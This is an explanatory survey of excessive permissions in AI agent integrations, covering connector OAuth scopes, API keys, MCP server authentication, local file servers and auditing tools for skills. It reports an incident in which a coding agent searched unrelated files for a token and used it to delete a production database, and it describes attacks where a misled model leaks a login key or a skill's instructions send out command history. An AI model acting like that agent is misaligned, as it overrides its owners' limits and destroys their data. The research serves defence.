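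The limits a product enforces can differ from those on its token, as with ChatGPT's connector for SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files within an organisation. Microsoft's Sites.Selected permission lets an administrator restrict an app to particular sites, but live search doesn't support it, according to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*. The connector instead uses permissions such as Files.Read.All and Sites.Read.All, which cover everything the signed-in user can open, and OpenAI enforces a separate list of permitted site collections.

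Claude's connectors have also gained authority. In August 2026, Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reported that Claude could send mail, as well as share, move and trash files in Google Drive. Zhu and colleagues had found no excess in Claude's Gmail connector, whose request allowed the same 32 methods that a read-only connector needed, but sending mail requires more. The Drive connector now has tools that use the kind of permission Zhu and colleagues had counted as excessive. Anthropic says that Claude accesses Google data only when a user's request requires it and retrieves the minimum needed, but this describes how Claude uses its authority and doesn't reduce the authority it is granted.

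An administrator's setup can widen a request too. According to Anthropic's instructions for Claude Tag, a Google connector requests cloud-platform, a broad scope for Google Cloud, if the administrator leaves the scopes field empty. Even the read-only version of that scope authorises 565 methods by Xu's count. The first credential an administrator adds for a service also works in all of the organisation's workspaces and channels as soon as it is saved, unless the administrator restricts it beforehand.

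### Requesting scopes for each task

MiniScope can also run between an agent and a user's accounts and request permissions as tasks require them. The agent starts with no permissions. When the user asks for something, the agent submits a list of the methods it plans to call, and MiniScope finds the smallest addition to the agent's existing permissions that would cover them. The user can allow each new permission once, for the session or always, or refuse it. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. Before forwarding a call, it checks the call against the permissions tied to that token.

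In the film-night example, the agent first requests read-only access. After reading the message, it changes its plan to include deletion, and MiniScope prompts the user to approve full access to Gmail. A user who notices that a simple reply shouldn't need this can refuse, but the agent then aborts the task without sending the reply. If the user had already chosen "always allow" for full access, MiniScope would not prompt them again, and the deletion would go through.

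A developer might instead ask a language model to choose the scopes. Zhu and colleagues tested this with synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They gave each model the planned methods and a table of the scopes that authorise them, then asked for the minimum set of scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, matched it in 20–34%.

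When the three proprietary models were wrong, they usually requested more access than the task needed. They rarely requested too little, except on multi-step Outlook tasks, where the scope names are misleading. The open-weight models more often requested scopes that couldn't complete the task. Services with deep hierarchies had the most errors. On Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, error rates could exceed 40% even when a request needed only one method. On Dropbox, the better models made almost no errors.

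For requests that spanned several applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices allowed 1.47 times as many methods as MiniScope's on average, and GPT-5's allowed 1.12 times as many. MiniScope's grants allowed about 30 methods across the dataset, so a typical excess at Claude's ratio would be around 14 methods. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

Some of the supposed mistakes may also have been reasonable choices. Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as over-privileged if it was sufficient but broader, by their measure, than MiniScope's. As Xu's BigQuery example shows, one grant can authorise more methods than another and still allow fewer changes to data. A model that chose such a grant to avoid unnecessary write access would be counted as over-privileged.

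Calculating the scopes also adds less overhead than asking a model. MiniScope added 1–6% to an agent's running time. Asking a model added about $0.063 to the cost of each request involving several applications, because the prompt had to include all their scopes and methods.

The larger burden may be on the user's attention. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write three months of Gmail requests, then simulated users with different habits. They report that users had to confirm permissions for 18–60% of requests, depending on their habits. That range doesn't seem to include the most permissive user, who always chose "always allow" and saw prompts only for the first few requests. By then the agent had every permission it would need for the remaining months, much like a connector that asks for everything at the start.

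Grouping methods into scopes reduced the number of prompts. A simulated user who decided case by case had to confirm about a quarter as often as with a system that asked about each method separately. But no real people took part, so the study doesn't show how many would read the prompts or how soon they would start clicking "always allow".

### Microsoft 365 apps

Microsoft's app marketplaces provide a much larger sample, but less information about each app. Longo and colleagues found 8,232 add-ins for Microsoft 365 in September 2025. The main marketplace doesn't publish their full permissions, so the researchers set up a test organisation and used a program to install the add-ins, which worked for 432. They also collected apps from the Teams and SharePoint stores and from their own university's Microsoft 365 system, which has more than 35,000 users. After cleaning the data, they had both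 a description and a list of permissions for 1,069 apps.

A program then sorted the apps into 24 topics by their descriptions, and three anomaly detectors compared each app's permissions with those of others in its topic. All three flagged the same 139 apps, or 13% of the 1,069. The 13% isn't an estimate for all 8,232 apps, partly because the analysis left out apps that requested no permissions on installation.

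Some of the flagged permissions are hard to explain. The project management app monday.com requested UserAuthenticationMethod.ReadWrite.All, which lets it read and change how everyone in an organisation logs in. No other project management app in the sample requested as much access. Officely, an app for booking desks, could delete any chat message in the organisation.

Mindomo, an app for drawing mind maps, is a less clear case because it does need to save files. It requested Files.ReadWrite.All, and Longo and colleagues object that this permission extends to every file in the organisation. That is true only of the application version, but the delegated version also covers far more than mind maps.

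AI meeting assistants tended to request more permissions than other kinds of AI app, and about 20% requested more than ten. This may be partly because an assistant that joins calls, takes notes and schedules the next meeting needs several kinds of access. AI translation apps give a better hint of excess, because almost 40% requested a single permission while others with similar functions requested 10 to 20.

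An app's permissions can be anomalous because they are unusually limited. Brochesia, which helps on-site workers solve technical problems over Teams, requested eight permissions that each applied only to the team where somebody installed it. Few developers use these resource-specific permissions, so the detectors flagged the app for what was probably good practice. TeamOrgChart, which draws organisation charts, stood out because it requested only basic sign-in permissions, too few for that task.

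The detectors may also have missed excessive permissions that were common among apps on the same topic. HubSpot and Applauz, which describe themselves as notification tools, requested permission to read Teams conversations. They were among the least anomalous apps in the sample because other notification apps often requested the same permission.

To check the results, Longo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare the descriptions and permissions of the most and least anomalous apps. It rated most of the least anomalous apps as safe. It usually rated the permissions of the most anomalous apps as fitting the description but risky, typically because they covered a whole organisation. This supports using the detectors to decide which apps to inspect first. It is weaker evidence of over-privilege, because a permission can be both risky and necessary.

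The researchers also inspected eight flagged apps themselves and concluded that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions of the individual apps support a count of only four. They criticise the permissions of monday.com, Officely, Vacation Tracker and Seismic for Outlook, accept those of Brochesia, Podio and Vizerto, and say that TeamOrgChart has too few. The sample is too small to show what share of the 139 apps were over-privileged, and the study didn't observe which permissions any app used.

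Most of the 1,069 apps aren't AI agents. The most common topics were file management, security, notifications and e-learning, while AI translation had 19 apps and AI legal assistants had 12. The findings are still relevant to companies that connect agents to Microsoft 365, because those agents request permissions from the same catalogue and need approval from the same administrators.

### Web logins and ordinary cloud apps

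Excessive requests were a concern before assistants had connectors. *Exploring Privacy Implications in OAuth Deployments* (2021) examined websites that offered login through Google, Facebook, Apple or LinkedIn, and found that both the sites' implementations and the data the login providers made available varied considerably.

Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen (2023), in *Everybody's Looking for SSOmething*, crawled 100,000 popular websites in October 2021 and found OAuth logins on 6,211. Of these, 1,151 (18.5%) requested at least one "non-minimal" scope, meaning more data than the minimum the login provider would share. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) cite this figure in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, which argues for narrower permissions between agents. They describe it somewhat differently, as the share of OAuth deployments on the web that request unnecessary scopes.

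A non-minimal scope can be necessary. A dating site may need a user's age, for instance, and a diagram editor may need to save files. The figure also depends heavily on Twitter, which accounted for 491 of the 1,151 sites. Twitter offered developers only three levels of access, and 75% of the sites that used its login chose one that could write to the user's account. By comparison, 8% of sites using Facebook's login and 3% of those using Google's requested non-minimal scopes.

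To test whether sites needed the extra data, Dimova and colleagues took 100 sites that requested more than the minimum, cut each request to the minimum and tried to log in.

| What happened after they removed the extra scopes | Sites |
|---|---|
| Login worked with no visible effect | 65 |
| The site asked the user for the missing information after login | 24 |
| Login failed or produced an error | 11 |

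When the 24 sites were tried again with the full permissions, eight still asked for the same information, so those eight apparently did not use the data they had already received.

If these 100 sites are typical, about 12% of the websites with OAuth logins requested scopes that their login didn't need. That is a better estimate of unnecessary requests than 18.5%, but it may still be too high because the researchers looked only at the page that appeared after login, and a site might have used the extra permissions for something else.

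Another of their comparisons partly avoids this problem. Of 3,000 sites that offered several login providers, 706 (23.5%) requested more through one provider than through another. Sites with both Facebook and Google logins often requested a user's birthday from Facebook but not from Google, so they could evidently provide an account without it.

Ordinary cloud apps are closer to today's connectors, since they also work with people's mail, calendars and files. Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, examined 62 apps from Google's Workspace Marketplace and judged that 50 (81%) requested more data than their described functions needed. Two of the researchers judged the apps independently, then resolved their disagreements. The team chose apps to cover many categories and stopped adding more when ten in a row showed no new kind of data access, so the percentage may not hold for the whole marketplace.

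Of the 62 apps studied, seven needed data once, at installation, and 36 needed it only when the user did something. The other 19, such as a digital picture frame that fetches new photos every day, needed it on a schedule. Yet an OAuth grant normally lets an app fetch data at any time while the grant lasts.

The 81% isn't comparable with Zhu and colleagues' six connectors out of nine, because it is based on a much stricter definition of need. AwardWallet, for example, extracts travel plans from flight confirmation emails. Gmail has no scope for flight confirmations, so the app has to request access to all of a user's messages. AwardWallet therefore has far too much access relative to the data it uses. MiniScope's calculation considers only the scopes that a service offers, so the same request could have a ratio of 1.

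## API keys, static tokens and servers with no login

An integration that uses an API key has no consent page to audit. Any limits on the key appear only in the settings of the service that issued it. Researchers therefore tend to count the kinds of credential these integrations use, which is easier than finding out how much each credential allows.

### What a static key authorises

Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, offers several kinds of static credential with different levels of access. The broadest, an account token, gives access to everything in a user's account, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. Railway's *Public API* guide describes two narrower ones. A workspace token gives access to everything in one workspace, and a project token works only in one environment of one project, such as the copy that developers use for testing.

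Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task, searched unrelated files and found a token meant for jobs like managing web domains. It used the token to delete the company's production database. Railway (2026) confirms that this was a long-lived account token. The token's intended purpose didn't limit its use, because the API checks what a token allows and has no record of why somebody created it.

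Many services issue only one kind of key, which opens every operation they offer. In *An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues attribute this to services having designed their tokens for people, who can't manage very fine-grained permissions and are assumed to use broad ones sensibly. Broad keys worked well enough for scripts, because programmers decide in advance which calls a script makes, but an agent decides while it runs. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's API responded to the agent in the PocketOS case just as it would have to an automated deployment job.

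To offer OAuth, a service has to run an authorisation server, and many don't run one. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) gives this as the reason many MCP tools ask users for API keys.

Even when a service offers a narrow key, that key may not cover the task. Railway user 0xsikipon found in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that a project token can create and delete volumes, the disks on which an application keeps its data, but can't rename them. The rename request doesn't include the environment, so the API has nothing to check the token's limit against. A deployment script that renames a volume therefore needs a workspace or account token. The workspace token gives access to far more than one volume, but it isn't excessive for that script given the permissions Railway offers.

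Passwords, which open the whole account, are usually worse than API keys. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. With either, an administrator uploads the credential to Microsoft's servers, and Copilot sends it with every request. But an administrator can often give an API key an expiry date and a limited scope, and can revoke it without disabling the account that created it. An account that Copilot reaches by password also can't require a second login step, such as a code from a phone.

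### One key behind every tool

An MCP server typically reads its key when it starts and uses it for every request. Suppose Alice's employer runs a server for its customer database with one tool that looks up a customer and another that adds a note. The server's key can also delete customers. In normal use the model can't do this, because it can only call the two tools. But the database service accepts any operation the key allows, regardless of which tools the server offers, so only the server's code prevents a deletion. A bug in the lookup tool could expose the rest of the key's authority, and a person who copies the key gets all of it.

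Zhang and colleagues note that tools on the same server usually share its memory and environment variables. A weakness in a harmless tool can therefore affect a dangerous one.

The server also gives the key's permissions to everyone who uses it. If Alice and ten colleagues use the company's server, the database receives the same key for all of them and can't apply their individual limits. If the key permits deleting customers, an intern who isn't allowed to delete them can do so through the server unless its developer wrote a check to prevent it.

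Keys are easy to copy because of where people keep them. Users often paste them into the default configuration files for Claude Desktop and the code editors Cursor and VS Code, and Winterford and colleagues found that every user of the computer can read these files. They also cite a scan by the security company GitGuardian, which found at least one secret in 202 (5.2%) of the repositories it copied from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and scanned.

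*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 79% of servers that use API keys read them from environment variables. Skverer's employer, Astrix, which sells software for managing such credentials, released a free tool that fetches the key from a protected vault instead. This makes the key harder to steal, but Skverer acknowledges that it doesn't limit what the key can access or how long it stays valid.

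### Remote servers with and without a login

The largest measurement of live servers is by Zhou and colleagues, from May 2026. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected systems. They sent each address the opening message of an MCP session, and 7,973 responded as live servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one false positive.

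| Login required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who can reach a server in the first group can call its tools. How much that allows depends on the server, and one that searches public documentation doesn't need a login. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers, though they don't say how many, and most seemed to be tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's customer management system, meant only for internal use. It let anyone query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 40.55% is therefore a poor guide to how many servers expose something valuable, but a single mistake like this can be serious.

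The percentages are also based on network addresses rather than distinct products. When the researchers examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as duplicates, such as several copies of one deployment, and found that another 32 required no login. They didn't examine the other two groups this way, so it isn't clear how the percentages would change if each product counted once.

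The 1,118 servers were those that let a new client application register automatically. Connection failures and corporate access controls ruled out many of them, leaving 119 that the researchers could test from end to end. All 119 had at least one security flaw, and together they had 325. The most common kind, found on 115 servers, was weak checking of the applications that register. This flaw can let an attacker obtain access that a user meant to give to someone else.

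These flaws affect who gets a token, and over-privilege increases what that person can do with it. Of the 119 servers, 81 hold a second grant for another company's service. An attacker who takes over a user's session on one of them can also act on the user's account with that service, as far as the second grant and the server's tools allow. The result for the 119 servers may not hold for all 2,428 OAuth servers, because the researchers tested only those with automatic registration, where the most common flaw occurs.

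Whether a server has a login may depend more on its host than on its developer. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 servers from two public registries and reached 76. Smithery, a registry that also hosts servers, puts an OAuth login in front of the ones it hosts.

| Where the server ran | Reached | Required a login | Open | Failed during the test |
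|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery | 56 | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| Elsewhere | 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Sohail notes that developers who care about security may also be more likely to choose such a host, so the table doesn't prove that the host causes the difference. But the table suggests that Zhou and colleagues may have overstated the share of open servers in general. They say their search engines can miss servers behind content delivery networks, which stand between a website and its visitors. In Sohail's sample, 65 of the 76 servers, including most of those with logins, were on Cloudflare's content delivery network.

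In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) reports a much higher figure. Padilla tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found that 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. But Padilla left out servers that responded to the first message by requiring authentication, as servers with OAuth normally do, so the sample was bound to contain few servers with OAuth. Many of the 380 required a key or token instead. In one scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential.

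### What open-source servers hold

Zhang and colleagues studied the code of MCP servers instead of probing live ones. They collected 1,609 open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and analysed a random 200 in detail. They excluded the least popular projects by requiring more than 20 stars, which are users' bookmarks.

| How the server gets its authority | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
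| API token | 95 | 47.5% |
| The user's approval alone | 85 | 42.5% |
| Username and password | 9 | 4.5% |
| OAuth | 6 | 3.0% |
| Other methods | 5 | 2.5% |

The study's headline figure, that 52% of authorisation relies on tokens and passwords, adds two rows together to give the share of servers that use coarse kinds of credential. The study didn't inspect the tokens issued to these servers, so it doesn't show how many were too broad.

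The 85 servers in the second row make no authorisation check of their own and rely on the host application to ask the user before each call. Many of them work on local files and programs and run with the user's own rights. Zhang and colleagues doubt that approval is much of a safeguard, because the user sees only a rough description of the tool and can't tell what its code will do. Some hosts also don't ask before every call, as Zhu and colleagues found with Codex.

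The "other" row includes some of the more careful designs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) treats its MCP server as a separate party in its cloud's access control system and gives it specific permissions. In some sensitive cases, the server may change only data it wrote.

To see what the servers can do, the researchers traced which outside functions each tool's code could reach. A language model then identified the privileged calls, and people checked its answers. Servers had an average of 14.38 tools (14.6 based on the study's total of 2,923 tools) and 40.74 privileged API calls.

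| What the call does | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches public content from the internet | 3,272 | 40.16% |
| Reads private data on a remote service | 1,948 | 23.91% |
| Runs commands or reads and writes local files | 902 | 11.07% |
| Changes data on a remote service | 882 | 10.82% |
| Manages cloud services | 565 | 6.93% |
| Controls a personal application | 306 | 3.76% |
| Other | 273 | 3.35% |

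The average of 40.74 privileged calls per server overstates how powerful a typical server is. The largest category, public web content, hardly involves the user's authority, although Zhang and colleagues point out that searches can cost money and expose the model to malicious text. Without that category, the average falls to about 24. One AWS server also has more than 400 tools and over 2,000 privileged calls, about a quarter of the total. With public web content included, the other 199 servers average fewer than 31 calls each.

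Zhang and colleagues argue that a tool should ideally call only one privileged API, so the average of 2.79 per tool means that many tools may violate least privilege. This doesn't follow, because a single task can require several privileged calls. A tool that replies to an email, for example, has to fetch the message and send the answer. Splitting it into two tools would halve the count per tool, but the server would still hold the same token.

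The number of calls is also closer to a measure of need than of excess, because it reflects the operations the tools use, while over-privilege depends on how many more the credential allows. If a token allows 100 operations, a server that uses 40 of them has less excess authority than one that uses two. The count is more useful as a rough indication of how much damage a misled model could do through a server's tools. By that measure, the main concern is the 29% of calls that run commands, change remote data or manage cloud services.

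Two security vendors have published similar counts. Skverer's study for Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README, the page that introduces a project. About 30% were not real MCP servers, so the often-quoted 5,200 servers are closer to 3,600. About 53% used API keys or access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. In another 26.4%, the README mentioned credentials but the model couldn't identify the kind. Skverer suspects that the model also misjudged whether some servers needed credentials at all. If the unidentified ones divided the same way as the rest, the OAuth share would be about 12%, still far below the share using static credentials.

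Winterford and colleagues did their study for Okta, which sells login and identity software and so has a commercial interest in replacing static keys. They read the published configuration files of other companies' plugins for Security Copilot. API keys worked with 75% of the plugins, passwords with 20% and OAuth with 5%. They don't give the number of plugins, and if there were only 20, 5% would be one plugin. They partly blame the security products, whose makers hadn't added better login methods just for one AI assistant.

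### Why the OAuth shares differ so much

The share of integrations with OAuth ranges from 3% to 30% in these studies.

| Study | Sample | What the researchers classified | OAuth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | The login to the MCP server | 30.45% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers, mostly without those that demanded a login | The login to the MCP server | 8.2% |
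| Skverer (Astrix) | About 3,600 open-source servers | Credentials that the README mentions | 8.5% |
| Winterford and colleagues (Okta) | Security Copilot plugins, number not given | The plugin's login to a security product | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 open-source servers | Mainly the server's access to the service behind it | 3.0% |

Among servers that used a credential, 51% had OAuth in Zhou's study and 5% in Zhang's, so servers without any login don't explain the gap between the overall figures of 30% and 3%.

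One reason for the gap is that many open-source servers run on people's own computers, where the client normally doesn't log in through OAuth. A remote server often has many users with separate accounts, which is the situation OAuth was made for.

The two teams also studied different connections. Zhou and colleagues tested how a client logs in to the MCP server, while Zhang and colleagues mostly recorded how the server gets access to the service behind it. A server can use OAuth for the first and an API key for the second. Smithery's OAuth login, for example, determines who may call a server but doesn't change the key the server holds. A company that sees "OAuth" in a product description should therefore ask which connection uses it.

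None of these shares measures how often integrations are over-privileged. An OAuth grant can be very broad. Winterford and colleagues found that the remote MCP servers they examined gave an agent the same access as the user who approved it. With Atlassian's server, for instance, an administrator couldn't let agents edit wiki pages without also letting them change project tickets. A Railway project token is static, but it may well give narrower access than these OAuth grants.

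### One authorisation for several callers

A server can also give its authority to people or programs that its owner never approved. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. A user authorises a server once, and the server saves the result, such as a token or a note in memory that access is allowed. It then uses this saved authorisation to carry out later requests without checking who sent them. Any other agent or script that can reach the server acts with the first user's authority.

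This is another form of the confused deputy, in which Hardy's compiler couldn't determine which of its two authorities to use. Here the server can't identify whose request it is serving, and neither can the service behind it, which receives a valid credential every time. Huang and colleagues attribute the fault to how developers write their servers rather than to MCP, which allows a server to keep an authorisation but doesn't specify who may use it afterwards.

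The study examined 6,137 open-source servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. A program traced the code that handles each incoming call to any sensitive operation and looked for an authorisation check along the way. When the code was ambiguous, the program ran the server and observed whether the call succeeded. In a test on 100 projects, it found 90–92% of the authorisation checks and had a false positive rate of 4–5%.

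Huang and colleagues report that 2,846 of 6,137 servers, or 46.4%, were insecure. The true share is probably higher, because their breakdown by popularity lists 2,554 secure servers and its percentages imply a total of about 5,400. This suggests that about 700 servers were never classified. Excluding them, the insecure share is 53%.

| Weakness | Servers |
|---|---|
| Checks made during calls, but incomplete or based on shared memory | 1,639 |
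| No authorisation check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result saved and reused | 242 |

The rows add up to more than 2,846, apparently because one server can have several of these weaknesses. Popular projects were no more secure. Of the servers with more than 1,000 stars, 35% were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer, though the first group had only about 66 servers.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who can reach the server. If it runs on Alice's laptop and accepts calls only from her chat application, there is little risk of it confusing one caller with another. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can already send calls to an authorised server, and they didn't measure how many of the 2,846 are open to outsiders. Their list of sensitive operations also includes ordinary network requests, so a tool that only fetches public data could count as insecure.

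For a server with several users, the remedy is to tie each authorisation to the caller who gave it and check on every call that the two match. OAuth makes this easier because the server can hold a separate token for each user, which lets the service behind it apply that user's limits. With one shared key, the server has to enforce each user's limits itself.

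## Local servers and skills that run with the user's own rights

A local MCP server or a skill's script normally runs with the user's own rights, so it can access files, run commands, and use the network. Neither requests scopes, so an auditor has no list of permissions to compare with the task.

### A file server for one project folder

The Model Context Protocol guide to local servers uses the Filesystem Server as its example. This server gives the model tools for reading, creating, moving and searching for files in the directories that the user lists in a configuration file. Suppose Alice wants help with a report in one project folder but lists her whole home directory so that she won't have to edit the configuration for her next project. The tools can now read her tax returns and overwrite her photos, although the task needs only the project folder. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats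 to MCP systems, gives much the same case as an example of excessive permissions.

If Alice lists only the project folder, the tools should stay inside it because the server's own code checks each path against the list. But the operating system still lets the server process do anything Alice's account can do. The guide warns that the server "can perform any file operations you can perform manually."

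| Alice's setup | What the tools should open | What the process could open |
|---|---|---|
| Home directory listed | Her home directory | Everything she can open |
| Project folder listed | The project folder | Everything she can open |
| Project folder listed, server in a sandbox | The project folder | The project folder and the files the server needs to run |

The difference between the first two columns of authority matters when the server's check has a bug. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a bug in the Filesystem Server, which checked only whether each requested path began with the permitted one. If Alice had listed the folder "report" as permitted, the server would also have opened a neighbouring folder called "report-private".

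Anthropic's Git server had a similar flaw. Its git_add tool prepares files for the next saved version of a project, but it didn't check that the files were inside that project. An attacker who influenced the model could make it add a login key from elsewhere on the computer, then call another tool that displays the prepared changes, including the key. Alice might approve both calls, since they are ordinary Git operations. Her approval doesn't restrict which files the process can reach. A later version of the server rejects files outside the project.

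Many servers that aren't mainly for handling files can reach them. Huang, Tang and colleagues had a language model classify 4,806 servers by their tools, and 2,131 (44.3%) appeared able to handle files. Of these, 787 (16.4% of all the servers) weren't classed as file tools. They aren't necessarily over-privileged, because a server of almost any kind may need to save its settings or remember something between sessions. The researchers used the mismatch only to find servers worth inspecting. In later tests, they confirmed 150 cases in which a tool went beyond the boundary they had inferred for it, usually by returning a fake secret they had planted outside it.

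MCP has never enforced a limit on which files a server can access. Its roots feature let a client tell a server which folders were relevant, but Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots* describes these as "advisory boundaries, not an access grant." The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecates roots and tells developers to pass folders to the server in its configuration or in each call. Either way, the server's own code has to keep it within those folders.

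Security guidance from Model Context Protocol (2025) requires an application that installs local servers with one click to show the user the exact command and get explicit approval, but it only recommends running the server in a sandbox. The command may show which folders the user has listed, but it doesn't show everything else the user's account lets the server do.

### What the code of 2,562 servers could do

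Local servers don't request scopes, so researchers have looked in the servers' code for evidence of their authority. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, collected 2,562 MCP applications from the directory MCP Market. Their program parsed each application's source code, excluding bundled third-party libraries, and searched for calls to four kinds of sensitive API.

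| Kind of API | Typical use | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Sending web requests, looking up addresses | 1,438 | 56.1% |
| System | Running other programs, changing environment settings | 1,237 | 48.3% |
| File | Reading and writing files | 613 | 23.9% |
| Memory | Sharing or inspecting memory | 25 | 1.0% |

An application can appear in several rows. The system row is probably the most important, because a program that can run commands can often use them to reach files and the network, even if its own code never calls a file or network API.

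The study concludes that less popular applications make more aggressive use of dangerous APIs, but its figures suggest the opposite when divided by the size of each group. It reports 1,837 "API calls" for projects with 10 or fewer GitHub stars, far more than for any other group. But the totals for all the groups add up to exactly 2,562, so they must be counts of applications, and the least popular group is the largest.

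| GitHub stars | Applications | Used system APIs | Used file APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 68% | 52% |
| More than 1,000 | 57 | 93% | 67% |

Popular projects may use these APIs more often because they have more features and code, and so are likely to contain at least one such call. The table therefore doesn't show that popular projects are more dangerous, but it gives users no reason to assume that they use these APIs sparingly.

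Categories also need to be compared by share rather than by count. Developer tools have the most applications that use system APIs because the study includes 626 of them, of which 54% use these APIs. The share is 81% among the 77 security and testing applications and 40% among the 72 collaboration tools. This is roughly what one would expect if need explained much of the use, since a testing tool often has to start the program it tests, while a chat integration usually doesn't need to start other programs.

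Code analysis can show which operations a program contains and could run if somebody called the right function with the right input, but it can't show whether a task needed them. Li, Li and colleagues say that MCP applications frequently operate with excessive privileges, but they counted calls without comparing them with any task. One of their case studies is a blog-publishing server that runs Git commands and copies files. Publishing a blog from a Git repository plausibly requires both. The fault they found was that the server didn't clean its input, so an attacker could add commands that would run with the user's rights.

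The counts are also a poor measure of how much authority a process holds. An application with no system calls in its code runs under the same account as one with fifty, and an attacker could use everything that account allows through a malicious update or a flaw in one of the application's libraries. Zhang and colleagues' count of privileged calls has the same limitation for servers that run locally.

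### An auditing tool for risky capabilities

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a tool that checks a server before anyone deploys it. The tool first searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and patterns associated with risky operations, such as running a command or writing a file. It can also run the server in an isolated container, send it hostile inputs, and record the files it opens, the commands it runs and the network connections it makes. It combines the findings into a weighted risk score and recommends ways to confine the server.

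"Over-privileged" in the paper's title means roughly "able to do risky things". In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer has written a server that reads local financial reports. The tool rates the server's ability to read files as high risk and recommends restricting the folders it can see. The advice is good, but the server's whole purpose is to read files, so a person still has to decide which folders it needs.

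The evaluation mainly tests whether the tool detects capabilities. On MCPTox, a benchmark of 491 poisoned tool descriptions based on 45 real servers, the tool flagged 367 (74.7%). The paper also reports 100% detection, but only for samples whose descriptions contain explicit signs of a capability, which is what the tool searches for.

A second test used nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Searching the code worked for the two Python servers but not the seven JavaScript ones, because the tool couldn't yet analyse JavaScript. When the tool ran the servers, it flagged all nine. But five of the JavaScript servers got the same score, 60.7, though their flaws ranged from outdated packages to misleading names, so the score may reflect their shared behaviour more than their flaws. The test included no safe servers, so it didn't measure how often the tool raises false alarms. Huang, Huang and Milani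 Fard acknowledge that pattern matching can flag harmless code and miss operations that a developer has disguised or called indirectly.

### Two tests for a skill's actions

*SkillScope*, a study by Wu and colleagues, comes closer to measuring need because it runs skills on particular tasks. A skill is harder to audit than a server because much of what it does may be written in English. An agent chooses a skill from short descriptions, loads its instruction file, and runs its scripts when the instructions call for them. A sentence telling the agent to collect "sufficient context" can lead it to open private files even if the skill contains no suspicious code.

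One real skill in the study, deep-work, records periods of concentrated work and draws a heatmap of them. Graphing the last seven days requires only the local records. The skill also tells the agent to send the report to somebody on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect the computer's identifiers, network settings and command history to send.

Wu and colleagues apply two tests to each sensitive action that a skill performs for a request:

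- **Authorisation:** Does the request cover this operation, including the data it uses, where it sends them and its side effects?
- **Necessity:** Does the task still succeed without the action? To find out, the program removes the action and runs the skill again. The second run must keep the main steps and effects that the user asked for and still achieve the user's goal, though its output can differ from the first.

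With *a* for the action and *p* for the request, the rule is:

over-privileged(a, p) = not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p)

The main example is repo-assistant, a skill that analyses code repositories. It can inspect recent changes, collect information about the user's computer, write a report and send it to an outside address. In one request, the user asks the skill to include details of the computer's environment in its analysis and to synchronise the report. Sending the report passes both tests because it is authorised and the skill can't fulfil the whole request without it.

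In another request, the user wants only a local summary of risky changes, but the skill also reads environment files that may contain secret keys, looks at recent commands and sends the report out. The request doesn't cover these actions. If the program removes the sending step and reruns the task, the user still gets the summary, so that step is also unnecessary.

Testing only for necessity or only for authorisation would miss some cases. Suppose a skill can summarise code only by uploading it to an outside service. The skill's design makes the upload necessary, but a user who asked for a local summary hasn't authorised it. In other cases, a request to review a repository might authorise reading all of its files when the task needs only a few.

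### Finding excess in 68,312 skills

To apply these tests at scale, Wu and colleagues built a program that turns each skill's instructions and scripts into one graph of actions. A language model, GPT-5.1, compares the actions with the skill's declared purpose and flags suspicious ones. For every path to a suspicious action, the model writes a request that should lead an agent along that path. The program then runs the skill with and without the action in an isolated environment, and the model judges the results.

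They collected skills from two public marketplaces, ClawHub and Agent Skills Marketplace.

| Stage | Skills | Share of valid skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 110,046 | |
| Valid after removing duplicates and unavailable skills | 68,312 | 100% |
| Had at least one suspicious action | 8,328 | 12.2% |
| Confirmed as over-privileged for at least one task | 6,590 | 9.6% |

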